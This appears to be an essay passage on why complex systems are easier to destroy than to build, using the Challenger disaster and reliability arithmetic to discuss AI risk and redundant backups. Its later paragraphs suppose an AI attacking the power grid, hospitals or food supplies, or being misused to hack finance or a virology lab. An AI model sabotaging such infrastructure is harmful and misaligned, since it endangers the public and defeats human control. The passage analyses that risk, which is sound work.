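The need to be self-sufficient limits what an AI can build and maintain much more than what it can destroy. Jones argues that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up the risks. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which depended on thousands of parts and broke apart in 1986 after one of them, a rubber seal, failed.

The same asymmetry applies to any system with many essential parts. Small failure rates add up, as they do for a robot on a long job. If 100 parts each work 99 per cent of the time, independently, the whole system works only about 37 per cent of the time. A builder who wants a reliable system has to improve all 100 parts, whereas an attacker has to break only one. Jones worries that someone could misuse an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Neither attack would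 require many robots or a new power plant, because the attacker would use existing equipment.

An AI that depended on the electricity grid would have a strong reason not to destroy it. But that would not restrain an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, or one acting for a person who did not care what happened to the AI. It also would not deter an AI from attacking things it did not need, such as hospitals or food supplies.

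Defenders can reduce this advantage by duplicating essential parts. If each of the 100 parts has an independent backup that also works 99 per cent of the time, the whole system works about 99 per cent of the time. Backups help much less against a deliberate attack if they run the same software as the originals, because the attacker can use one flaw to disable both.
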